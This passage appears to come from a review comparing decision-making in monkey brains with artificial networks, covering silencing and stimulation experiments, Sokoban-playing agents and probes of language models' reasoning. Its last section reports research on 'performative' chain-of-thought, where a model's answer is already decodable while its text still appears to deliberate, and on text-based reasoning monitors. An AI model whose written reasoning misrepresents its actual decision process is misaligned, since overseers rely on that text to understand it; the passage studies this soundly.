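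The noise may also have more structure than the basic model assumes. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, replaced the model's unpredictable moment-to-moment noise with noise that fluctuates slowly, as brain recordings do. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation*, a brain-imaging study, found activity building up over several seconds in sensory, association and motor areas, and proposed that this network-wide accumulation generates the movement. Both accounts keep accumulation to a threshold, but they differ on how much of the build-up is due to chance.

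The readiness potential may not be specific to movement either. *Free Will and Neuroscience*, a review, cites an experiment by Alexander and colleagues in which the potential also preceded decisions made without moving, and its size did not depend significantly on whether people moved. The potential could still help predict an action, but this finding makes it harder to interpret as a command to the muscles.

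Fluctuations with a leak of 0.5 per second cannot explain the seven-second prediction that Soon and colleagues reported, because only 3 per cent of the rise would be present that early. A bias from previous choices could last long enough. If someone switches hands on 60 per cent of trials, a decoder that detects only which hand they used last can predict the next one with 60 per cent accuracy. Mochol and colleagues could decode the monkeys' previous choice on 81 per cent of trials from prefrontal activity before the dots appeared. This does not establish whether the people in the scanner had such a habit, but a decoder could predict their choices with 60 per cent accuracy seven seconds ahead even if they had not yet decided.

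## Silencing the neurons that predict the choice

Decoders can predict a coming choice from activity in many brain areas, but that does not show which of those areas the monkey needs to make the choice. To find out, experimenters temporarily stop a group of neurons from firing and measure how the monkey's choices change.

### How silencing works

One method uses muscimol, a drug that imitates GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. The experimenter infuses it through a thin tube, and nearby neurons usually stop firing within about 15 minutes. Muscimol acts on cell bodies but not on nerve fibres that pass through the area. Another method, chemogenetics, uses a virus to carry the gene for an artificial receptor into the neurons. Months later, the experimenter gives a drug that activates the receptor and suppresses the neurons. The experimenter can then vary the dose without putting a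 needle into the brain each time.

The effects of both methods last a whole session, so researchers compare behaviour before and after the drug, or on different days. They also run sessions with saline or a sham infusion, because tiredness and practice can change performance too.

The effect on choices can take two forms. If m is the strength of rightward motion (negative for leftward), a standard description is

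log odds of choosing right = β(m − α),

where β is the monkey's sensitivity to motion and α is its bias. The table shows an unbiased monkey that is right on 90 per cent of trials at one motion strength, and what happens if it loses sensitivity or acquires a bias.

| | Chooses right, leftward motion | Chooses right, no net motion | Chooses right, rightward motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before silencing | 10% | 50% | 90% |
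| Sensitivity reduced by 68.5% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Bias of 1 unit of log odds against right | 4% | 27% | 77% |

Silencing an area that supplies the evidence should reduce sensitivity. LIP in each hemisphere mainly represents targets in the opposite half of the visual field. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere should therefore bias the monkey against targets in the opposite half, here called the affected side. It need not reduce sensitivity, because LIP in the other hemisphere still represents the evidence.

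### A strong predictor that the monkey could do without

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared LIP and MT in two monkeys. The monkeys watched a grid of 19 striped patches for about a second and judged whether the overall motion was left or right. The researchers measured choice probability on repeats of identical motion sequences, so differences in firing could not come from the stimulus. Choice probability averaged 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. By the calculation used earlier for MT, an observer counting one neuron's spikes on a single trial would guess the choice correctly about 64 per cent of the time in LIP and 53 per cent in MT.

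The comparison may favour LIP. According to the paper's methods, the researchers counted MT spikes during the motion, but LIP spikes from 500 to 100 milliseconds before the eye movement. By then the motion had usually ended, and the monkey may already have decided.

The researchers then infused muscimol where they had found the most neurons typical of each area. They used electrodes a millimetre away to confirm that the neurons were silent. In six MT sessions, sensitivity fell by 68.5 per cent. Sensitivity recovered when they moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not represent, so the monkeys had not simply become drowsy.

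In 21 LIP sessions, sensitivity fell by 3.7 per cent, enough to lower accuracy from 90 to 89 per cent, and the bias hardly changed. Neither effect was statistically significant. The reported statistics are compatible with a loss of sensitivity of up to roughly 9 per cent, still far smaller than the effect in MT. The monkeys also gave early and late motion the same relative weight as before, so they had not maintained their accuracy by relying on a different part of the stimulus.

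The muscimol did affect behaviour in another task, in which two targets flashed briefly and the monkey later looked at the remembered location of either one. With LIP silenced, choices of the affected side fell by an average of 8.9 per cent from baseline. In one session, they dropped from 56 to 31 per cent of all choices. Katz and colleagues concluded that the decision-related signals in LIP do not appear to be critical for judging motion.

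That conclusion applies to one arrangement of the task, in which an answer target was on the affected side but the moving stimulus was not. Katz and colleagues noted that nobody had tested silencing LIP with the stimulus on the affected side. Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions* reports a 2019 experiment by Yang Zhou and David Freedman that compared the two arrangements. Silencing the parietal cortex, which contains LIP, impaired the monkeys' decisions, especially when the stimulus was on the affected side. Parietal neurons may therefore matter more for judging what the monkey sees than for planning where it will look.

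### A bias that faded while the neurons stayed silent

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, silenced LIP and followed the effect through each session. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and two others judged which of two targets had appeared first. The researchers mapped the LIP neurons that kept firing before a delayed saccade and found that these spanned 6 to 10 millimetres from front to back. They used muscimol in three monkeys and the chemogenetic method in the fourth. They estimated that they had silenced about one and a half times as much cortex as Katz and colleagues had.

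In the first 100 trials after the first silencing, all four monkeys chose the affected side less often than before. In pooled data from the sessions that began with a clear bias, the monkeys were at first right on only about 60 per cent of trials when the correct target was on the affected side, compared with 80 to 100 per cent when it was on the other. The gap gradually narrowed and had nearly disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys given muscimol, the initial bias also shrank from one session to the next. In the fourth, higher doses produced a stronger bias, so the changing doses may have hidden any decline across sessions.

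The electrodes showed that the neurons stayed silent, so the drug had not worn off. At the end of the session, the researchers offered two of the monkeys a piece of fruit on each side, and both still preferred the unaffected side. The recovery was therefore specific to the trained task, which suggests that other neurons had taken over from the silenced ones during that task. These other neurons could have been in unsilenced parts of LIP, in the other hemisphere or in frontal areas.

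The moving dots were on the unaffected side, so poor vision of the dots cannot explain the bias. The bias was larger in the other task, where one of the two stimuli was on the affected side. This fits Zhou and Freedman's result.

Other experiments also suggest that the brain can adjust quickly. *Functional imaging reveals rapid reorganization of cortical activity after parietal inactivation* reports that brain scans of monkeys with LIP silenced showed increased activity when they chose a target on the affected side over one on the other side. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, suppressed MT neurons with light and found only transient effects on choices and confidence. Jeurissen and colleagues describe this as compensation within a single trial.

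### Could compensation explain the null result?

Katz and colleagues had considered compensation and argued against it. They found no change in accuracy or bias within a session, even in 13 sessions where they tested the monkeys during the infusion. The monkeys also did not become more resistant to silencing over successive sessions. In six further sessions, they put both answer targets on the affected side, so that the other hemisphere could contribute less, and again saw no clear effect.

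Frontal areas or the rest of LIP could have compensated in that last test. The test also could not reveal much of a bias, since the silencing would weaken the signals for both targets. The monkeys could still have compensated in the motion task even though their free choices remained biased, just as Jeurissen's monkeys recovered in the trained task but not in the fruit test.

Fading within sessions cannot explain the null result by itself. If a bias fell steadily to zero over 500 trials, its average over the first 409, the median length of Katz's sessions, would still be 59 per cent of its initial size. The smaller silenced volume may be a better explanation, because it could have left enough LIP neurons working from the start. In one session, Jeurissen and colleagues infused only 8 microlitres of muscimol instead of the usual 20, and saw no effect on behaviour. Katz and colleagues infused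 an average of 7.4 microlitres at a similar concentration. But the low-volume session was the fourth for that monkey, which may also have learned to compensate by then.

Jeurissen and colleagues also suggested that the conspicuous drifting patches in Katz's task gave the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence over time. Katz and colleagues also found no impairment with ordinary moving dots, but ran very few such sessions. The two studies suggest that LIP normally contributes to these decisions, but that monkeys can make them well when much of it is silenced.

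### Adding activity instead of removing it

Microstimulation adds activity to a brain area, much as steering adds a vector to a language model's hidden states. It can be brief, so experimenters can randomly mix stimulated and ordinary trials, and the brain has less time to compensate.

Hanks and colleagues applied weak current to 24 sites in LIP on half of the trials. The current made the monkeys choose the target in the neurons' response field more often, an effect equivalent to adding 2.1 per cent coherence to the dots for one monkey and 1.0 per cent for the other. They also reached that choice faster and the opposite choice more slowly. When there was only one target, the current did not change the timing of the eye movement, so it had not simply made the eyes quicker to move.

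In one monkey, the researchers could compare these effects with those of earlier stimulation of MT. In their drift-diffusion fits, current in MT changed the drift rate, as if the motion were 9.3 per cent stronger, while current in LIP shifted the accumulated evidence by 16.9 per cent of the distance to the bound. If the bounds are symmetrical, these fits imply that at 0 per cent coherence the monkey would make the favoured choice on about 67 per cent of trials with current in MT and 58 per cent with current in LIP. Extra activity in MT has a larger effect because it keeps adding to the accumulated evidence for as long as the monkey deliberates.

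This pattern supports the idea that MT supplies the evidence and LIP represents its running total. But current can also travel backwards along nerve fibres and excite the areas that send signals to LIP, so Hanks and colleagues could not rule out that some of the effect arose in those areas.

### Ending the decision

On single trials, the superior colliculus fires in bursts while LIP activity drifts. Stine and colleagues proposed that a burst occurs when the colliculus detects that LIP activity has reached the bound. Most bursts came just before the saccade that reported the choice, but 10.4 per cent of trials also had an earlier burst that did not end the decision.

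If this account is right, silencing part of the colliculus on one side should raise the bound for the target it represents. In a race between two totals, the monkey should then choose that target less often and more slowly. It should also become more sensitive to the motion, because its decisions would rest on more evidence. Stine and colleagues observed all three effects after infusing a very small amount of muscimol. In their fitted model, the bound for the affected target rose by 31.9 per cent after muscimol and by 6.6 per cent after salt water. Reaction times for that target rose by an average of 0.18 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for simple saccades to the same place, so slower eye movements explain only part of the delay.

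They also found that LIP activity built up for longer while the colliculus was partly silenced, and that firing before the end of the decision rose from 20.6 to 26.4 spikes per second. This suggests that LIP kept accumulating evidence, but the impaired mechanism for stopping the accumulation needed a stronger signal.

A higher bound explained only part of the bias, so the model also needed a constant drift towards the other target. Jun and colleagues had earlier found that silencing the colliculus produced a bias without the signs of a higher bound. Stine and colleagues suggested that the monkeys in that experiment may not have been accumulating evidence to a threshold. Experiments have yet to test whether the colliculus also ends decisions that monkeys report with another kind of movement, such as a reach.

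### What a null or a positive result shows

When silencing has no effect, the animal can perform that task without those neurons under those conditions, but the neurons may still contribute when they are working. As Jeurissen and colleagues put it, "causation does not imply necessity". Averaging can also hide an effect. Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions*, found that silencing parts of the cortex tended to increase a mouse's bias towards one side when the mouse was engaged in the task, but to reduce it when the mouse was already mostly favouring one side. Averaging across these periods could partly cancel the opposite effects.

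When silencing changes choices, the neurons matter to the behaviour, but the decision may take place elsewhere, because removing an area's output can disturb other areas that depend on it. Nam, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Somatosensory cortex shapes perceptual decision bias via the superior colliculus*, silenced touch-sensitive cortex in mice and shifted their bias in reporting a touch to the whiskers. After damage to the superior colliculus, silencing the cortex caused no further impairment, so the cortex had apparently been acting through the colliculus. A specific pattern of changes is better evidence for an area's role than an impairment alone. General disruption could explain why Stine's monkeys became slower, but not why they also became more sensitive to the motion.

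How well an area's activity predicts the choice can differ from how much the choice depends on that area, partly because choice probability excludes the effect of the stimulus, whereas MT's main contribution is to signal how the motion differs between trials. Suppose there is no net motion, and random variation in MT accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in the summed signal that determines the choice, with the rest arising later in the brain. If both sources are normally distributed, an observer who knew MT's contribution exactly would predict the choice correctly on only 60 per cent of trials. Yet if MT were the only source of motion signals, the monkey could not judge direction at all without it. Conversely, silencing an area that only received a copy of the finished decision would not change any choices, even though its activity would predict nearly all of them.

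A weak link between MT activity and choice may come partly from signals that return from later areas. To separate these from local signals, *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* measured choice probability in local field potentials, which are voltage fluctuations produced by many neurons together, before and after silencing the local neurons in MT and another visual area, V4. Any choice signal that remains in the voltage after silencing probably comes from elsewhere.

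## Artificial networks that take time to decide

Experimenters who silence or stimulate a brain can target neurons only roughly, and they can never run exactly the same trial twice. Artificial networks remove both limits. But the methods developed on monkeys assume that the decision forms over time, that noise makes trials with identical inputs end differently, that trials can be repeated many times, that the options are few and known, and that the choice happens at a definite moment. Some networks don't meet all of these assumptions.

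### Three clocks

| Clock | Can new evidence arrive between ticks? | Where randomness can enter | What ends the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of a recurrent network | Yes, if the input changes | The input, added noise, or the draw of an action | A fixed number of steps, or the network's own response |
| Layers within one pass | No | Usually nowhere | The last layer |
| Written tokens | Usually only the model's own text | The draw of each token | The model's answer, or a length limit |

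*Empirically Identifying and Computationally Modeling the Brain–Behavior Relationship*, a study of how people categorise scenes, uses two of these clocks. It defines a recurrent network's reaction time as the number of recurrent steps needed to reach a set level of confidence. For a network without recurrence, it counts layers instead. Because the researcher chooses the confidence level and the network may continue computing after reaching it, the measure shows when an answer becomes readable, which may be earlier than commitment.

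A language model passes through all its layers for every token it writes, so its processing time can be counted in both layers and tokens. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) measured how far the hidden state moves between one token and the next, and between one layer and the next. In models trained to reason, both distances tended to be larger when the answer was correct, especially on mathematical and scientific questions. Neither distance is a decision variable, because a move towards answer A and an equal move towards answer B give the same value.

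Anyone fitting a drift-diffusion or race model to a language model would first have to choose a measure of decision time. The number of tokens written before the answer looks like a reaction time, but Furuya and Tanimura note that models often keep writing after they have reached the correct answer. This would violate the usual assumption that non-decision time is roughly constant. Even a good fit to answers and token counts would not show that the language model accumulates evidence, since extrema detection can fit such data too.

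### Noise, replay and full access

With fixed weights and no added noise, a network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Choice probability is then undefined, because identical stimuli never lead to different choices. Adding noise to the stimulus or the units can make the choices vary, as can sampling each action from the probabilities the network assigns.

Where noise enters a network limits how well a decoder can predict its choices. Suppose two networks each choose right over left on 60 per cent of repeats of the same input. In the first, noise enters early and the final activity fully determines the choice, so a perfect decoder could predict every trial. In the second, the activity is identical each time and a random draw from the output probabilities decides the choice, so no decoder can be expected to predict more than 60 per cent of trials, even with a record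 of every unit. In a language model, though, each drawn token becomes part of the next input, so later hidden states contain the results of earlier draws.

Peixoto and colleagues could check only one leaning per trial, but a researcher can check more than one in an artificial network by replaying it exactly. When the probe shows a leaning to the left, the researcher can copy the network's state, make one copy answer immediately and let the other continue until the probe reverses. The researcher can also restart the saved state 100 times with fresh noise. The fraction of runs that end in "right" estimates the probability that a calibrated probe should give, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

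This test works only if the network can answer sensibly when interrupted. The monkeys had practised with stimuli of many durations, but a network trained to answer only at the end may respond arbitrarily halfway through.

### How a trained network selects and accumulates evidence

Recurrent networks trained on perceptual decisions are the closest match to the monkey experiments. *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) compared one such network with recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys viewed dots that varied in both motion and colour, and judged one or the other depending on a cue. The analysis covered 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-neuron units in and around the frontal eye field. Most were recorded in separate sessions, so the results describe activity averaged across trials.

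They reduced the averaged activity to its 12 strongest patterns and used regression to find separate coding directions for choice, motion, colour and context. As evidence accumulated, activity moved gradually along the choice-coding direction. Motion also pushed it along the motion-coding direction, even when the monkey had to judge colour. Strong irrelevant motion pushed it further than moderate relevant motion, yet hardly affected the choice. The brain had therefore not filtered out the irrelevant motion before it reached these neurons. The same held for colour in one monkey, but the other monkey's colour signals were ambiguous.

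To see how a circuit could ignore an input it clearly receives, the researchers trained a recurrent network on a similar task. Its inputs were noisy numbers representing motion and colour, plus a signal indicating the context. Training adjusted the connections until the output at the end of each trial was +1 for one choice or −1 for the other. The network reproduced the main patterns in the recordings, and the researchers could examine its connections to find out why.

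They started with its fixed points, the states at which activity stops changing. If the state x follows dx/dt = F(x), then F(x) = 0 at a fixed point. Close to that point, a small displacement u follows approximately

du/dt = Ju,

where the matrix J describes how each unit's activity affects every unit's rate of change. The eigenvalues of J give the rates at which displacements grow or shrink in particular directions. At each fixed point along the network's choice direction, one eigenvalue was close to zero and the rest were strongly negative. A displacement therefore persisted in one direction and died away in all others.

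In each context, these fixed points formed a line, called a line attractor, with a stable state for one choice at each end. The network's position along the line stores the accumulated evidence. A second direction, the selection vector s, determines how much of an input the network keeps. After a brief input pulse u, the state settles back onto the line, shifted along it by s · u (the sum of the products of their matching entries).

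In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate is the position along the line. A motion pulse moves the state by (0.5, 0.5) and a colour pulse moves it by (0.5, −0.5). The selection vector is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context.

| Pulse | Position just after the pulse | Final position, motion context | Final position, colour context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
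| Colour | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

A decoder that reads the position just after a motion pulse would decode the same leaning in both contexts, although the network then doubles it in one and erases it in the other. Using the selection vector as the decoder's weights would instead give the final position right after the pulse. The direction in which activity moves during a decision can therefore differ from the direction that best predicts the outcome.

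When Mante and colleagues trained a network only on strong evidence without internal noise, it developed a saddle point instead of the line, and its state quickly moved towards one of the two choices. Its dynamics resemble the attractor account of premotor cortex more than steady accumulation. The same architecture can produce either kind of dynamics, depending on whether the task rewards waiting for more evidence.

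A match between network and brain does not show that they use the same mechanism. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models directly to the monkey recordings and found two that performed equally well. In one, context changed the recurrent dynamics, as in the trained network; in the other, it slightly changed the inputs. The trained network shows that the first mechanism is possible, but the recordings do not exclude the second.

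### Agents that choose when to answer

Mante's network received its evidence as ready-made numbers and answered at a fixed time. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained agents that saw the moving dots as 55-by-55-pixel images and chose when to respond. Layers of visual filters fed a recurrent layer, and at each step the agent could answer left, answer right or wait. It earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.1 for answering outside the stimulus period.

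The training method discounts later rewards, which penalises slowness even though the rewards included no explicit penalty for it. If each step multiplies a reward's value by 0.99, an agent that is 80 per cent likely to be right should wait ten more steps only if its accuracy would then exceed 0.80/0.99¹⁰, or about 88 per cent. Agents trained with less discounting were slower and more accurate, as the drift-diffusion model predicts for a higher bound.

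The agents were right more often than the 80.3 per cent that an accumulation model could achieve from a single time step of motion. Agents trained only on noiseless motion did not exceed that level on average. Agents without a recurrent layer could still do the task, apparently by waiting for one extreme sample. Because the researchers had removed these agents' memory, they had a reason to expect this strategy, which nobody has when fitting a monkey's behaviour.

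In the recurrent layer, 72.9 per cent of units changed their activity at a rate that depended on motion coherence, much as LIP neurons do. Activity just before the response was most consistent with a falling threshold. Wispinski and colleagues trained a logistic decoder on this layer. The decoded choice reversed more often when motion was weak, and reversals corrected errors more often than they introduced them. A noisy decoder can produce both patterns, so rerunning the network from saved states would be a stronger test.

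Some reversals were visible in the behaviour of another set of agents, which controlled a simulated arm and sometimes started towards one target before turning to the other. These changes tended to correct errors, although the evidence was much weaker in the ten agents (p = 0.048, one-sided) than in 13 people doing a similar task (p = 0.00003). The agents had no internal noise or delays, and responded faster and less variably than animals do.

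### Networks built to accumulate

In these agents, accumulation emerged from training. Other researchers build it in, usually to predict how long people take to recognise an image. The drift-diffusion model cannot predict these times alone. As *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* points out, it cannot take an image as input, so the modeller has to estimate the drift rate from people's responses.

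*The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) describes a model that replaces the drift rate with a vision network. At each step, RTNet draws new connection weights at random from learned distributions, so the same image yields slightly different evidence each time. It adds up the evidence for each option until one total reaches a threshold. The paper compares RTNet with 60 people who identified noisy digits under instructions to be fast or accurate. For individual images, RTNet's accuracy, response times and confidence correlated with the participants' more closely than any competing model's did.

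*Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* reports that RTNet is more consistent than people when shown the same stimulus repeatedly. RTNet is also so slow to run that the researchers fitted its two main performance parameters to the average participant instead of to each person. Accuracy alone is a weak test of RTNet's mechanism, because a different network in *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer* performed the digit task about as accurately as both RTNet and the participants.

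Two other models use different stopping rules. In *RTify*, Cheng, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent vision network so that its number of steps matched human reaction times. They trained another version to balance speed against accuracy, without using human data, and it still accounted well for people's reaction times. In a further version, they joined a vision network to Wong and Wang's two-equation decision model, so that the evidence came from an image instead of a coherence setting.

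*Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) describes a model that turns an image into simulated spikes and updates the probability of each answer as the spikes arrive. The model stops when the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, falls below a threshold. With two options, this rule is the same as a pair of bounds on the log odds. A threshold of 0.29 bits, for example, corresponds to 95 per cent certainty, or log odds of 2.94, as in the earlier example of Wald's test. The entropy rule also works with more than two options. The model does not yet handle evidence that changes over time, so it cannot do the moving-dots task.

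In *Spiking Neural Models for Decision-Making Tasks with Learning*, Jaffard, Mezzadri and colleagues (2025) proved that the behaviour of a spiking neural network approximates a race between drift-diffusion processes with correlated noise. The network learns categories through local changes to its connections, and its output neurons race to a set number of spikes.

The designers built the running total into all of these models except the recurrent network in *RTify*, so a researcher can read it without a decoder. These models show that accumulation can reproduce human response times, but not that a network trained for some other purpose would accumulate evidence.

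### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the game Sokoban, the player has to decide on a sequence of actions. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that plays the game well. It learns from rewards alone, without an explicit model of what its moves will do. The version in the experiments below has three recurrent layers, each of which updates three times before every move.

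In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a network forms a plan in advance. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. Other probes predicted the agent's own path. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square, and did far better than a probe given the square's contents instead. The predictions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

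The researchers then made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates. The probes' predictions improved steadily over these updates. Since the training labels were the moves the agent later made, this shows that the decoded plan came closer to the agent's eventual behaviour, not that the plan got better. Similarly, a decoder of a monkey's choices improves as the monkey settles on an answer, even if the answer is wrong.

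In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that six thinking steps at the start raised the network's success rate by 4.7 per cent. On levels that the network solved only with these extra steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Their probe predicted more than 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead.

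The agent also gained time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step carried a 0.1-point penalty. The probe's score (on a scale where 100 is perfect) was 51 at the start of these circles, compared with 68 at matched times in other episodes. It then rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. Forcing the agent to think for six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. This circling is roughly comparable to a monkey's reaction time, since the agent delays longer when its plan is less complete.

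### Changing the plan

To test whether the decoded plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with the range across the network's three layers.

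| Route changed | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Taufeeque and colleagues used ordinary difficult levels and a more precise edit. If p is the probe's weight vector and h the hidden state, the smallest change that raises the probe's output to a target value α is

h′ = h + p(α − p · h)/‖p‖²,

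which they applied only when the output was below α. For box directions, this produced the specified move 49.3 per cent of the time. They also reported a "best-case" rate of 82.5 per cent, which counts a success if any of three alternative directions works without leaving the box stuck. Three independent attempts at 49.3 per cent would succeed at least once in 1 − 0.507³, or 87 per cent, of cases. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how reliably an edit produces a particular move.

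Some of the edits failed because the network tended to resist pushes that would have trapped a box. After the researchers stopped editing a poor plan into the network, it usually formed a better one, so it was still deliberating in the sense used for monkeys.

A probe can also pick up signals that predict the plan without helping to produce it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the network's 96 channels directly instead of using probes. Each channel stores one number for every square. The paper found that 59 of them represented future paths, often in a single direction, such as "a box will move right from here". Editing the channels for the agent's own path changed its next action in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for the corresponding probe. For boxes the gain was small, from 82.5 per cent with the probe to 86.3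 per cent with the channels.

In another test, erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute them from the current image, cut the success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Part of the difference arises because there are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still cut the rate by 41.3 per cent. Monkeys with a silenced LIP recovered within a few hundred trials, but this network could not learn to compensate in the same way because its weights were frozen.

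The channels also competed through their connections, as in attractor models. In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. The weights were biased towards "down", which broke the tie. Without added noise, an exact replay would produce the same winner every time, whereas a monkey's choices vary at 0 per cent coherence.

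## Probing language models while they reason

In Sokoban, researchers could compare a decoded plan with the moves that followed. When a language model reasons in text, they can examine both the words it has written and its hidden states, and its final answer may be predictable from one before the other. Several groups have trained probes on hidden states partway through a chain of thought, usually without altering the states or interrupting the model. Probes used this way can show what is predictable and when, but they cannot test whether the model has committed to an answer.

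### A probe that looks back over the text

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, as they worked through multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall and is easier than GPQA-Diamond, which contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They trained probes on MMLU-Redux responses to predict which of four letters the model would eventually give, whether or not it was correct, and applied the same probes to GPQA-Diamond.

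They used attention probes, which take a weighted average over all the tokens so far and learn which ones deserve the most weight. For each token i, the probe computes a relevance score qᵢ and, for each option, an evidence score vᵢ. In the form that *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) gives for a similar probe, the weights and the total score for an option are

wᵢ = e^(qᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(qⱼ)

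score = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ.

Suppose three tokens have relevance scores of 0, 0 and 2.08, which give weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If their evidence for option B is −1, 1 and 3, the weighted total for B is 2.4. If the model then writes a fourth token with a relevance of 0 and evidence of −1, the total falls only to 2.1, because the third token still has most of the weight. The output of a probe that read only the newest token would drop from 3 to −1.

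Averaged over all positions in the MMLU-Redux responses, the best attention probe predicted R1's answer with 88 per cent accuracy. A linear probe that read one token's hidden state at a time was 32 per cent accurate, against about 28 per cent by chance. A language model can attend to the hidden states of earlier tokens, so it does not need to copy an answer into each new hidden state. In LIP, by contrast, fixed weights on current activity work well throughout most of a decision, because earlier evidence can affect the choice only if some current activity still carries it.

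The comparison may exaggerate the difference because Boppana and colleagues trained both probes with settings chosen for the attention probe, whose accuracy had ranged from 25 to 88 per cent across the settings they tried. Single states also contain other useful information. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied individual states from a chain of thought into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately, and recorded which copies led to the correct answer. Linear probes could predict from a single state whether copying it would succeed. Their average AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen successful case above a randomly chosen failed one, was 0.84 for one 8-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.5 for chance.

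### Easy questions and hard ones

To find out when the answer became apparent in the text, Boppana and colleagues gave a second language model the question and the reasoning so far. This monitor had to predict the first model's final answer, or reply "N/A" if the text didn't clearly indicate one.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe was accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, both started much lower, and for R1 they improved at almost the same rate. The researchers measured the difference between the slopes of the two accuracy curves:

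| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Suppose that as position in the text goes from 0 to 1, the probe's accuracy rises from 80 to 100 per cent and the monitor's from 40 to 100. The slopes are then 0.2 and 0.6, a gap of 0.4. The measure compares rates of improvement, so a probe that stayed 15 points ahead of the monitor would have a gap of zero. The contrast between easy and hard questions is also much weaker in GPT-OSS. Its probe was right only 51 per cent of the time on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 68 per cent for R1's.

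Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if still working it out. In one example, the probe gave over 90 per cent to one answer from the beginning, and its reading did not change as R1 went through all four options three times.

Part of the gap came from the monitor's instructions, which barred it from solving the question itself. On an easy question, a reader who ignored that rule could often predict the model's answer before the first word of reasoning by working out the correct one. The probe had no such restriction. It also had access to the hidden states for the question, and its predictions were already above chance while the model was still processing the question. An early prediction therefore shows that the text has not yet stated the answer, but not that the hidden states contain anything a good reader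 could not infer from the question.

A confident reading also doesn't show that the model has committed to an answer. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence reached 90 per cent for an answer that was right in an older version of the language. At step 38 the model turned to Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. R1's probes were well calibrated, so about one in ten readings of 90 per cent should turn out wrong. The researchers also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, which tests more directly what it would have answered. The results broadly matched the probe's.

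On MMLU-Redux, probes could generally read the answer earlier in larger models. In a version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. One model may need to work through several steps to answer a question that another can answer from memory.

### When the answer appears only at the end

The answers to some tasks are hard to guess early. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed single hidden states on 12 tasks, including one in which the model had to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times. In a model trained on the tasks, the probe's probability for the final answer was about 0.5 after each of the three digits before the last, and 0.97 immediately after the last. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, showed the same jump.

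Steady progress would also produce this apparent step. If the last digit has a 50% chance of being the one counted, an odd count with one digit left doesn't help predict whether the final count will be odd. In the dot task, by contrast, a partial total favours one answer. When a model counts digits, a probe trained on the running count might therefore show it advancing digit by digit while a probe trained on the final answer stayed at chance.

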